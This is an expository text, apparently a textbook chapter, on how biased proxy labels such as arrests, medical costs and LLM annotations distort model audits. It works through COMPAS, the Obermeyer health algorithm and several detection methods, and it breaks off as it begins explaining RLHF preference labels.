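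A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequencies, so that 40% of the people who score 0.40 have a label of 1. The model that includes area is perfectly calibrated in both columns. Training moves scores toward the expected label, so good calibration is mainly evidence that the training worked.

Fairness audits usually compare error rates between groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of people labelled 0 whom the model rated high risk, and the *false negative rate* is the share of people labelled 1 whom it rated low risk. Suppose a man commits a burglary but escapes arrest, so his label is 0. If the model rated him high risk, he counts as a false positive, even though the model was right. If it rated him low risk, he counts as a success. In experiments on biased labels, Li and colleagues found that performance gaps measured on recorded labels can lead designers to misidentify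 which group is disadvantaged. A correction based on such a gap could then help the wrong group.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS and is now called equivant, disputed this. The two sides disagreed about which fairness measure to use but calculated their measures from the same records.

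ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, for people assessed in 2013 and 2014. It took outcomes from criminal case records on the county clerk's website, the sheriff's jail records and the state's prison records. The reporters matched people by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%.

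ProPublica counted a new offence as recidivism if it led to a jail booking, and used a two-year window for most of the analysis. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It based this rule on its reading of Northpointe's definition, which required an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. In its main story, ProPublica called its measure "the same benchmark used by the creators of the algorithm". According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's rebuttal analysed the same data samples as ProPublica.

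The table summarizes ProPublica's counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no recorded reoffence (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a recorded reoffence (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
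| Recorded as reoffending, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the differences in the two error rates. Northpointe replied that the last row, which statisticians call the *positive predictive value* or PPV, was similar for both groups. Several researchers then showed that a score generally cannot equalize all of these measures if the groups have different rates of recidivism. The reason is an identity that links them:

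FPR = r / (1 − r) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and r is the share of the group who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different r, their FPRs must differ. Both sides took r from the arrest and court records.

The counts also contain a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) plotted defendants by the date of their assessment and found that ProPublica had not applied its two-year cutoff to recidivists. ProPublica therefore kept people assessed too recently for two full years of follow-up if they had a new offence, but dropped them if they did not. This makes recidivism look more common than it was. Correcting the error would change the percentages, but they would still describe recorded recidivism.

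In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova asked how the results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being recorded. They called these people *hidden recidivists*. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed no wrongful arrests and complete records for Black defendants.

Suppose that 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no recorded reoffence in ProPublica's data had reoffended, which would raise the white recidivism rate to the Black rate of 51%. If COMPAS had rated all 296 low risk, the white false positive rate would be 29% and the false negative rate 60%. If it had rated them all higher risk, the rates would be 4% and 37%. The Black false positive rate of 45% and false negative rate of 28% are outside these ranges. On these assumptions, the gaps in error rates would remain even if both groups reoffended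 equally often, contrary to some people's suggestion that the gaps merely reflected different rates of recidivism. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gaps would usually be larger.

Northpointe's evidence is also sensitive to missing crimes. COMPAS passed a standard test of equal calibration for both races, but Fogliato and colleagues calculated that 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would be enough to make it fail. That was the most damaging score. When they limited how many could share one score, 30 were still enough.

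The *AUC*, a common measure of ranking accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist. It was about 0.69 for both races. If 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the true AUC for white defendants could be anything from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84.

Crimes that don't lead to arrest can also make a sound tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. The score would have passed the calibration test if just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, provided those who escaped had the right mix of scores.

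### Methods that search for wrong labels

Some methods look for mislabelled cases without access to true labels. If the argument above is correct, they must get their extra information from an assumption.

Much of this work builds on a procedure from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The procedure trains models on parts of the data so that every case gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it. For each label, it then averages the predicted probability of that label among the cases that carry it, and uses this average as a threshold. It counts a case labelled 0 as a probable 1 if the case's predicted probability for label 1 exceeds that label's threshold, and it treats cases labelled 1 in the same way. The analyst then removes the suspect cases and trains a new model on the rest.

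Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, people may mislabel leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but every photograph of a leopard has the same chance of being labeled a jaguar. For arrest records, this would mean that police catch the same share of offenders everywhere, so an auditor who makes the assumption has already chosen the even-policing column.

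We can see the consequence by applying the procedure to the 2,000 people in the example. The threshold for a label of 1 is the average score of the 600 people arrested:

(400 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.20) / 600 = 0.33

The same calculation for the 1,400 people not arrested gives a threshold of 0.71 for a label of 0. Everyone in the heavily policed area has a predicted arrest probability of 0.40, which is above 0.33, so the procedure flags all 600 unarrested people there as probable offenders. Everyone in the lightly policed area has a predicted probability of no arrest of 0.80, which is above 0.71, so it flags the 200 people arrested there as probable non-offenders. But under uneven policing, all 200 of those arrests were correct, and the lightly policed area has 300 offenders who were not arrested, compared with 100 in the heavily policed area. Removing the flagged cases would make the model's bias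 worse.

This is a harsh test because confident learning works best when the features nearly determine the true class, as a clear photograph of a leopard does. A single column of addresses is far less informative. Real recidivism files contain more information, but an AUC of 0.69 suggests that they also leave a lot uncertain.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, relaxed the assumption by running the procedure separately for each group. The error rate can then differ between groups, but within a group it still depends only on the true class. They tested this on 10,000 simulated cases in two groups. In the smaller group they changed 40% of the true 1s to 0, and in the larger group they changed 20% of the true 0s to 1, with a 5% error rate for everyone else. Their version found more of the wrong labels than the original procedure,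 especially in the smaller group.

The simulated data made the task easier than it would be with arrests. Within each group, the centres of the true 1s and true 0s were at least three standard deviations apart, so a wrong label usually stood out among its neighbours. The researchers also tested the method on real posts that might contain hate speech. It again found more of the wrong labels, but the researchers knew this only because the dataset included a second, more careful measure of hate speech, covering eight aspects of each post.

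Another approach is to look for training cases that cause mistakes. *Influence functions* estimate how much the error on a test case would change if a given training case counted for slightly more. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used images of handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled a random 20% of the training 9s as 4s. They looked for training images that increased the error on test images the model had got wrong. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the changed labels and flagged only 0.4% of the others. On chest X-rays, where they relabelled 20% of the positive cases of one condition as negative, the changed and unchanged labels were much harder to tell apart.

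Jørgensen and colleagues changed only the training labels, so the correct test labels supplied the information that the training labels lacked. With arrest records, the test labels omit the same crimes as the training labels. If a model gives a low score to a burglar who escaped arrest, the prediction matches the test label, so the test shows no error to trace.

### Measures of bias in a whole dataset

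Other researchers try to measure how biased a dataset is without identifying individual errors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposed a *data bias profile*, a short set of numbers to accompany a dataset. One number records how unequally the groups are represented, and another how well the other features predict group membership. The number for label bias, called *separation difference*, compares how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes in an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. It is the average of two gaps in AUC, one calculated within the groups and one across them.

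To test the measure, they changed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. This gave similar people different labels, which made the group's outcomes harder to separate. The measure rose on most of the datasets, but the increase was barely noticeable on the COMPAS data. This may be because rearrest is hard to predict, so the outcomes were already poorly separated before the labels were changed.

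The COMPAS test also started from ProPublica's recorded recidivism, so it could show whether the measure responded to errors the researchers had added, but not whether the original records were biased. An auditor who interprets a high value as label bias has to assume that correct labels would be about equally predictable in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

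### When the model learns the error

Methods that compare labels with a model's predictions can find a wrong label only where the two disagree. Suppose that everyone with a certain set of features reoffends, but the records miss some of them, who are then labeled 0 instead of 1. If the records miss 20%, a well-trained model predicts 0.80 for the whole group, and the incorrect 0 labels look odd. If they miss 80%, it predicts 0.20, and the correct 1 labels look odd. If they miss everyone, the model predicts 0, which matches every label, so these methods find no errors.

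Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) observed a similar loss of sensitivity in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces, after shrinking the outlines in some of the photographs of women. They used a form of confident learning to estimate how much of each outline was wrong.

The estimated error rate for women was 3.1% with no outlines changed, 9.3% with a quarter of the women's outlines shrunk, and 15.0% with half shrunk, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. But when all of them were shrunk, the measure of direction was less than half as large as when 50% were shrunk, and the errors looked less concentrated among women. The model had learned to draw smaller outlines for women, so it disagreed with the labels less often.

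Ordinary accuracy checks were also misleading. The researchers increased the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%. The gap in accuracy between men and women then fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original outlines. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect".

In arrest records, the labels for everyone in a neighbourhood depend on the same local policing. The model therefore can't learn from a random half of residents whose crimes were all solved. If the police consistently miss certain people's crimes, the model will learn that pattern and its predictions will match the labels, so an audit that uses only those labels will count the predictions as correct.

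Disagreement does not prove bias either. In a set of skin-lesion images, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before Parikh and colleagues altered anything. They attribute the gap to differences in how difficult the images were or how people had outlined the lesions.

### What label-only checks establish

Held-out tests show how well a model predicts its label in the population that supplied the data. That is enough when the designers want to predict the label itself, as in the sheriff's forecast of jail bookings. Checking the data file can also expose mistakes made in assembling it, such as ProPublica's missing cutoff.

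If there are no wrongful arrests, the recorded labels rule out a true offending rate below the arrest rate. Under the same assumption, Fogliato and colleagues proved that, for white defendants in the COMPAS data, the score cannot have both missed less than the recorded 48% of true reoffenders and wrongly flagged more than the recorded 23% of the others.

An auditor can also calculate how much hidden offending it would take to overturn a result. For COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that if about 7% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the score might fail a common calibration test, whatever those defendants' scores were. An auditor can calculate that threshold from arrest records alone, but needs evidence about crimes that did not lead to an arrest to find out whether the true share exceeds it.

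## Audits that bring in a second measure

Courts have little evidence about crimes that did not lead to an arrest, but hospitals often hold several kinds of records on the same patient. The best-known audit that uses a second measure comes from medicine.

### Scoring the same model against another label

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial models help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited a widely used model in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), using records on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The study, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader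 *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, is unusual because the researchers had the model's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict.

That label was the patient's total medical cost in a given year, while the intended concept was the need for care. The model predicted cost from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

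The researchers first compared the scores with the label. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same, so the model was calibrated on cost for both groups. They then compared the scores with the patients' health, as measured by diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
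| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Cost depends on how sick people are and on how much care they get when sick, much as arrest depends on both offending and policing. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients receive less care because of poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat them. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are.

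To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile line with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the model was meant to predict, so it measures the size of the problem, not what a better model would achieve.

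Retraining gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, using as labels total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. In the remaining third, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. Patients in the chronic-conditions model's top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. One could defend any of the three labels, and the models' predictions were highly correlated, but switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group. A high correlation between models is therefore weak evidence that the choice of label does not matter.

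The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports a reduction of 84%.

A later analysis also supported using the health label, though only for some patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients at high predicted risk, its metric differed by 0.47 between the two races when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the differences were significant for every label tested.

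An auditor can score a model against another label if someone has recorded a second outcome for the same people. The comparison shows that the two labels disagree about a group, but the auditor needs other reasons to prefer one of them. Here, the reason to prefer blood tests is that their results do not depend on what an insurer paid. Diagnoses are more closely tied to cost, since a patient who never sees a doctor has neither a diagnosis nor a bill. Counting diagnosed conditions therefore probably misses more illness among people with poor access to care, and if so, the true gap is larger than the gap in those counts. For a recidivism model, the obvious second label is conviction, but it is a much weaker check because nearly every recorded conviction begins with an arrest.

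### Checking a sample of cases

If no second record exists, an auditor can investigate a small sample of cases to determine the outcome the label was meant to record. Auditors often take a shortcut and check only cases labeled 1, then calculate the share that are correct, called *precision*. This finds false alarms but does not measure *recall*, the share of true cases that are labeled 1.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 records have a label of 1. An auditor reads 100 of them and finds that 95 are right, so precision is 95%. The auditor then reads 300 of the 9,000 records with a label of 0 and finds that 12, or 4%, should have been 1. At these rates, the labels include about 950 true cases and omit about 360, so recall is about 73%. Each of the 300 records represents 30 records, so one more missed case would add 30 to the estimate, which is why measuring missed cases well takes far more reading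 than measuring false alarms.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows how much this can matter for labels made by AI. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate the pay premium for remote jobs. About 95% of the jobs labelled remote were remote according to the text of their postings. But employers had also marked 4,787 jobs as remote in a separate field, and the model had missed 55% of those.

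The model usually caught remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top, and often missed them when a long posting mentioned it once. Long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. Among otherwise comparable postings, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. Based on the uncorrected labels, remote jobs paid about 9% more than others, while the corrected estimate was about 15%.

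Farahat used the employers' field to separate the causes of the bias. Adding the missed jobs removed the bias, but taking out the false alarms did not. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about a third of the bias remained. The bias therefore depended more on which jobs the model missed than on how many, so most of it came from label bias.

To find missed cases, the auditor has to sample both labels. Farahat first divides the postings into ten groups by how likely the label is to be 1, given features such as industry and experience level, and then samples the 1s and 0s in each group separately. A pilot of 150 to 300 records covers every group. A second round follows the rule

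records to read in group s ∝ N_s × S_s

where N_s is the number of records in the group and S_s measures how much the effect of label errors varied there in the pilot. This sends most of the reading to large groups and to groups where errors do the most damage. A pilot with no errors in a group does not justify setting S_s to zero, because n clean records are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/n.

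That allowance mattered in the LinkedIn data. About 28,500 postings were labeled 0 and contained no keyword for remote work. Farahat's readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs, which puts the share of missed remote jobs in this group below about 0.9%, or roughly 250 postings. Before the second round, the limit was 3.3%, or more than 900 postings. A simple random sample of 250 from the whole dataset would have contained only about 18 missed remote jobs, too few to learn much about them.

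The auditor then subtracts the scaled-up false alarms from the labels' total and adds the scaled-up missed cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 minus 50 false alarms plus 360 missed cases gives 1,310. This correction removes bias whatever the pattern of errors, provided that every record had a known chance of selection and the readers judge correctly. The result is still uncertain. With 650 postings read, the 95% interval for the pay difference ran from about 8% to 21%. Labelling another million postings would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number that people have checked.

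Readers make errors too. Farahat had a person and a language model read the job postings, and they agreed on only 67% to 73% of them before a written rule settled questions such as whether hybrid jobs count as remote. Readers should also not see the outcome under study. When the person could see salaries, the share of jobs they judged remote rose with pay about three times as steeply as when salaries were hidden, although Farahat considers this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

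An auditor can often find the answer in a job posting, but a police file does not record a burglary that nobody reported. To use this design for reoffending, an auditor would have to sample people with and without new arrests and find out from a source other than police records whether they had reoffended.

### Asking offenders and victims

Researchers can also measure reoffending by asking people whether they have committed new offences. Das and Butts note that these self-reports cover a wider range of offences than the justice system learns about, but warn that people may not answer accurately or honestly, depending on where the interview takes place and how far along their case is. A man on parole, for example, has good reason to deny a burglary if he thinks his parole officer might see the answer.

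Victims have less reason than offenders to hide a crime, and surveys of victims count offences that never reached the police. But drug sales rarely have a victim to interview, and many theft victims never see the thief. Zilka and colleagues therefore needed surveys of both groups to estimate how much crime arrest records omit, and they still had to exclude property crimes when the victim could not describe the offender.

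Such surveys can reveal bias in the average scores of large groups, as they did when Zilka and colleagues compared Black and white people with similar estimated offending. But the surveys do not cover the individuals the model scores, so they cannot supply better training labels. Zilka and colleagues call it "essentially impossible" to estimate offending for individuals from such data. Even for groups, some combinations of year, offence and demographic category had too few respondents for a reliable arrest rate.

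Dishonest survey answers distort an arrest rate when people who were arrested and people who were not lie at different rates. Suppose that 2,000 people sold drugs last year and police arrested 100 of them, or 5%. If half of the arrested sellers and half of the others deny selling, the survey counts 50 arrests among 1,000 admitted sellers, which is still 5%. But if everyone who was arrested admits it, since the police already know, and half of the others deny it, the survey counts 100 arrests among 1,050 admitted sellers, or 9.5%. If this happened in only one of two groups, police would appear to arrest sellers in that group at nearly twice the rate of the other, even if the true rates were equal.

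When survey answers and arrest records disagree, an auditor can ask how dishonest respondents would have to be to explain the gap. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. If all offenders had the same chance of arrest, Black offenders would have to be less than half as likely as white offenders to admit these offences. That would be a large difference in honesty, though differences in how often or where people sell drugs could explain some of the gap.

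### How much error would overturn a conclusion

*Sensitivity analysis*, the method used in the hidden-recidivist calculations for COMPAS, applies the same reasoning to a model's evaluation. Suppose a risk tool has scored 1,000 people in one group.

| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested | 100 | 200 |

The false positive rate is 200 out of 700, or 29%. In a comparison group, whose records we will treat as complete, it is 20%, so the tool appears to be harsher on law-abiding people in the first group. Now suppose that h people in the "not rearrested" row did reoffend, and that the tool had rated a share q of them high risk. Moving them to the bottom row gives a true false positive rate of

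(200 − qh) / (700 − h)

This equals 20% when h = 60 / (q − 0.2).

| Share of hidden reoffenders rated high risk (q) | Hidden reoffenders needed to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75 |
| 67%, the same as among people rearrested | 129 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 20% or less | No number is enough |

The answer depends heavily on who the hidden reoffenders are. If they resemble the people police caught, the gap closes once there are 129 of them, which would mean that 30% of the group's reoffenders had escaped arrest. That is plausible, since many reported assaults and robberies never lead to an arrest. But some reoffenders in the comparison group also escape arrest, so the question for the auditor is roughly how much *more* hidden offending there is in the first group.

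Fogliato and colleagues avoid any assumption about q by using its extremes, 0% and 100%. Write α for hidden reoffenders as a share of the group, and p₀₀ and p₀₁ for the shares of the group who were not rearrested and whom the tool rated low and high risk. The true false positive rate then satisfies

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

With 100 hidden reoffenders in the example, α is 0.1 and the true rate lies between 17% and 33%. That range includes both the recorded rate of 29% and the comparison group's 20%.

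In the COMPAS data, the score's AUC for white defendants is 0.69 when measured against recorded reoffending. If 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, meaning they reoffended but the records missed it, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. The score might fail a common calibration test with only 4% hidden reoffenders, if those people had the most damaging mix of scores. The Pennsylvania score appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it might be correctly calibrated if 3% to 13% of them were hidden reoffenders. If more than 13% were, it could be underestimating their risk.

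Auditors can narrow these ranges by making more assumptions. For instance, they could assume that police catch every offender in a racial group with equal probability, which rules out the extremes. The difference between Memphis and Nashville in arrests for assault shows how wrong that assumption could be. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' ranges with a more general computer method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading" by creating false confidence. It is often more honest to report a wide range that rests on few assumptions.

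### Treating the intended concept as a hidden variable

Another approach treats reoffending as a hidden variable and estimates it from several imperfect indicators. Suppose 400 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend, though nobody knows the number. Police arrest 200 of the 400, and 240 of the 400 admit a new crime in confidential interviews. For simplicity, assume nobody is wrongly arrested or confesses falsely.

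If willingness to confess has nothing to do with arrest, half of the 240 people who confess, or 120, will also have an arrest. An analyst can infer from this overlap that police catch half of all reoffenders, so the 200 arrests imply 400 reoffenders:

200 × 240 / 120 = 400

The estimate recovers the true number even though the two indicators together miss 80 of the 400, but it assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated. One objection is that most indicators of crime come from the same agencies, so they miss the same people. The table shows how much that would affect the estimate.

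| Indicator used alongside arrest | People it identifies | Of those, arrested | Estimated reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, if candour is unrelated to arrest | 240 | 120 | 400 |
| Interviews, if people with an arrest are more candid | 240 | 160 | 300 |
| Convictions | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The objection holds for convictions. Everyone with a conviction was first arrested, so the formula implies that police catch every offender, and the estimate leaves out the 200 people who escaped arrest. Adding data on prison sentences would not recover them. With interviews, the method still detects some hidden offending even if the errors partly overlap, but it underestimates how much there is.

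An analyst cannot tell from the data which row applies. Two indicators give three counts: people identified by the first only, by the second only, and by both. The analyst needs all three counts to estimate three unknowns, which are the number of reoffenders and the share of them that each indicator identifies. No data are left to test whether the indicators' errors are independent.

Bayesian models let an analyst add outside knowledge explicitly. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build these models in layers. One layer describes how the features relate to the hidden outcome, and another how the hidden outcome and the features produce the recorded label. Each unknown number has a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about it before seeing the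 data.

In one application, Mikhaeil and colleagues predict diabetes from survey data that record only whether a doctor has diagnosed it. They assume that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and they estimate the difference from public health research. As a simplified example, suppose 9% of insured people and 6% of uninsured people have a diagnosis. If research suggests that doctors have diagnosed 75% of diabetes cases among insured people and 50% among uninsured people, then 12% of each group has diabetes. The full model makes this kind of adjustment while allowing for other features and for uncertainty about the diagnosis rates. They report that its predictions were more accurate and more equitable than those of a regression fitted to diagnoses.

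They also applied the approach to a stylized model of policing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had shown that, in this model, leaving out the neighbourhood can improve predictions of behaviour. With the right prior knowledge, a measurement model predicts behaviour even better, because it can give the neighbourhood its proper weight. But arrest data fit very different accounts of the neighbourhood's effects. The equations in both columns of this table are of the same kind as before, and they produce the same arrest data.

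| | Neighbourhood affects policing | Neighbourhood affects behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests | 0.4 | 0 |
| Effect of neighbourhood on behaviour | 0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of behaviour on arrests | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between past and future behaviour | 0.4 | 0.896 |
| **Correlation between neighbourhood and arrests** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| **Correlation between past and future arrests** | **0.224** | **0.224** |
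| Best weight on neighbourhood when predicting behaviour | −0.08 | 0.74 |

An analyst can observe only the two rows in bold. In the first column, the best prediction slightly lowers the scores of people from heavily policed areas, and in the second it raises them sharply. Because all the quantities follow normal distributions, no amount of additional arrest data would distinguish the two columns.

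Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that, in their version, the analyst needs strong priors about the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour, the effect of behaviour on arrests and how much behaviour varies between people. Where that knowledge is missing, they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumed values to see how far the predictions move. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make a similar point in a 2020 commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint. Many causal models can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

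### Comparing judges to recover missing outcomes

The methods so far deal mainly with wrong labels. Selective labels are a separate problem, because detained defendants have no label. Sensitivity analysis can address this too. Fogliato and colleagues point to work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou that obtains similar expressions for people whose outcomes are missing.

Courts sometimes provide better evidence by accident. If a court assigns cases to judges in rotation, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose three judges each hear 1,000 cases.

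| | Released | Rearrested | Rearrest rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Judge B | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Judge C | 900 | 260 | 29% |

An auditor who pooled everyone released would get a rearrest rate of 25%. But because the caseloads are alike, the other two judges would have had roughly the same results as Judge C if they had also released 900 people. Only 100 of Judge C's 1,000 defendants have no outcome. If all 1,000 had been released, between 260 and 360 would have been rearrested, or 26% to 36%.

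The range narrows if the judges broadly agree about who is dangerous and differ only in how much risk they accept. Judge C released 100 more people than Judge B and had 60 more rearrests, so about 60% of those additional people were rearrested. The 100 people Judge C detained should be at least as risky, which raises the lower limit to 320 rearrests, or 32%, well above the pooled rate. An auditor can repeat the calculation for each band of a model's scores to see whether the scores match what would happen if judges released everyone.

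The method needs many cases, near-random assignment of cases to judges, and at least one lenient judge. Judges must also affect rearrest only through the decision to release. If lenient judges also order electronic monitoring more often, the comparison mixes the effects of release and monitoring.

This design lets researchers estimate outcomes for detained people, but the outcome is still arrest. Random assignment makes the judges' caseloads alike, including in how heavily police patrol the places where defendants live. Comparing judges therefore cancels out the effect of policing without measuring it. To separate policing from offending in a similar way, researchers would need policing that varied at random. Even then, patrols might prevent crimes as well as detect them.

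### Whether the second measure is just another proxy

An audit's second measure can be imperfect, as diagnoses, interviews and expert readings all are, as long as its errors are independent of the label's. The audit therefore doesn't need a third measure to check the second, a fourth to check the third, and so on.

Let M be the second measure, and keep Y for the intended outcome, Y′ for the label and f(X) for a well-trained model's score, which equals the expected label. The audit compares M with the score, and the average difference among people with features X is

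E[M − f(X) | X] = E[M − Y | X] − E[Y′ − Y | X]

The right-hand side is the second measure's average error minus the label's average error. If both errors vary with X in the same way, they cancel and the audit finds nothing wrong. If the second measure's error is the same for everyone, it shifts all the differences equally, and the audit still shows how the label's error varies. The label's error varies, for example, between the two areas where half of the residents offend but police catch different shares of them.

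| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Offend | 50% | 50% |
| Arrested, and therefore the model's score | 40% | 20% |
| Admit an offence, if residents are equally candid | 40% | 40% |
| Admit an offence, if residents of the heavily policed area are more guarded | 30% | 40% |
| Convicted | 20% | 10% |

The interviews in the third row understate offending by 10 percentage points in both areas, but they correctly show no difference between the areas. Convictions come from a more careful process than arrests, yet they reproduce the error in the arrest records. If heavy policing makes people wary of interviewers, as in the fourth row, residents of the lightly policed area appear to offend more, and an auditor who trusted the survey would overcorrect the model.

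Using several second measures with different weaknesses reduces that danger. Wary offenders might hide their crimes from an interviewer, but their victims have no such reason to hide them, so a gap that appears in both kinds of survey is harder to dismiss. In the health data, blood tests and blood pressure readings supported the count of diagnoses. In the LinkedIn data, each source exposed faults in the others. Of the jobs that the language model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote, 86% were remote according to their text, so the employers' field was wrong. Employers had marked nearly 99% of the jobs whose only location was "United States" as remote, but many of those postings did not mention remote work, so the text was incomplete too.

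In practice, an auditor can stop looking for further measures when the result could be wrong only if several unrelated processes had produced the same error. Recidivism research seldom reaches that point because so many of its records begin with an arrest.

| Method | Label that departs from the intended concept | Outcomes missing because of a decision | Errors shared by the label and the second measure |
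|---|---|---|---|
| Score against another label | Detects it where the two labels' errors differ | Does not detect | Does not detect |
| Check a sample of cases | Detects false alarms, and missed cases if the sample includes records with a label of 0 | Detects only if the sample includes people without a label | Does not detect if readers rely on the same faulty records |
| Self-reports and victim surveys | Detects it for groups, but not for individuals | Does not detect unless the survey follows up the same people | Does not detect if candour varies in the same way as policing |
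| Sensitivity analysis | Shows how much error would change the conclusion, but not how much exists | Gives a range | Gives a range if the auditor allows for them |
| Hidden-variable model | Detects it if the assumptions about errors are right | Detects only if the model includes the decision | Detects only with outside knowledge of how the errors are related |
| Comparison of judges | Does not detect | Estimates them for groups | Does not detect |

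## What a preference label records

A company that builds a chatbot wants it to give helpful answers, but nobody can write a formula that calculates helpfulness. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct in the way that an answer to "Who is president?" can be, but the company can record which poem somebody picked. This record, called a preference label, stands in for helpfulness much as an arrest stands in for reoffending.

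### From a choice to a score

The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person chooses, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

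The reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number. Developers connect these numbers to people's choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger answer wins more often. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then:

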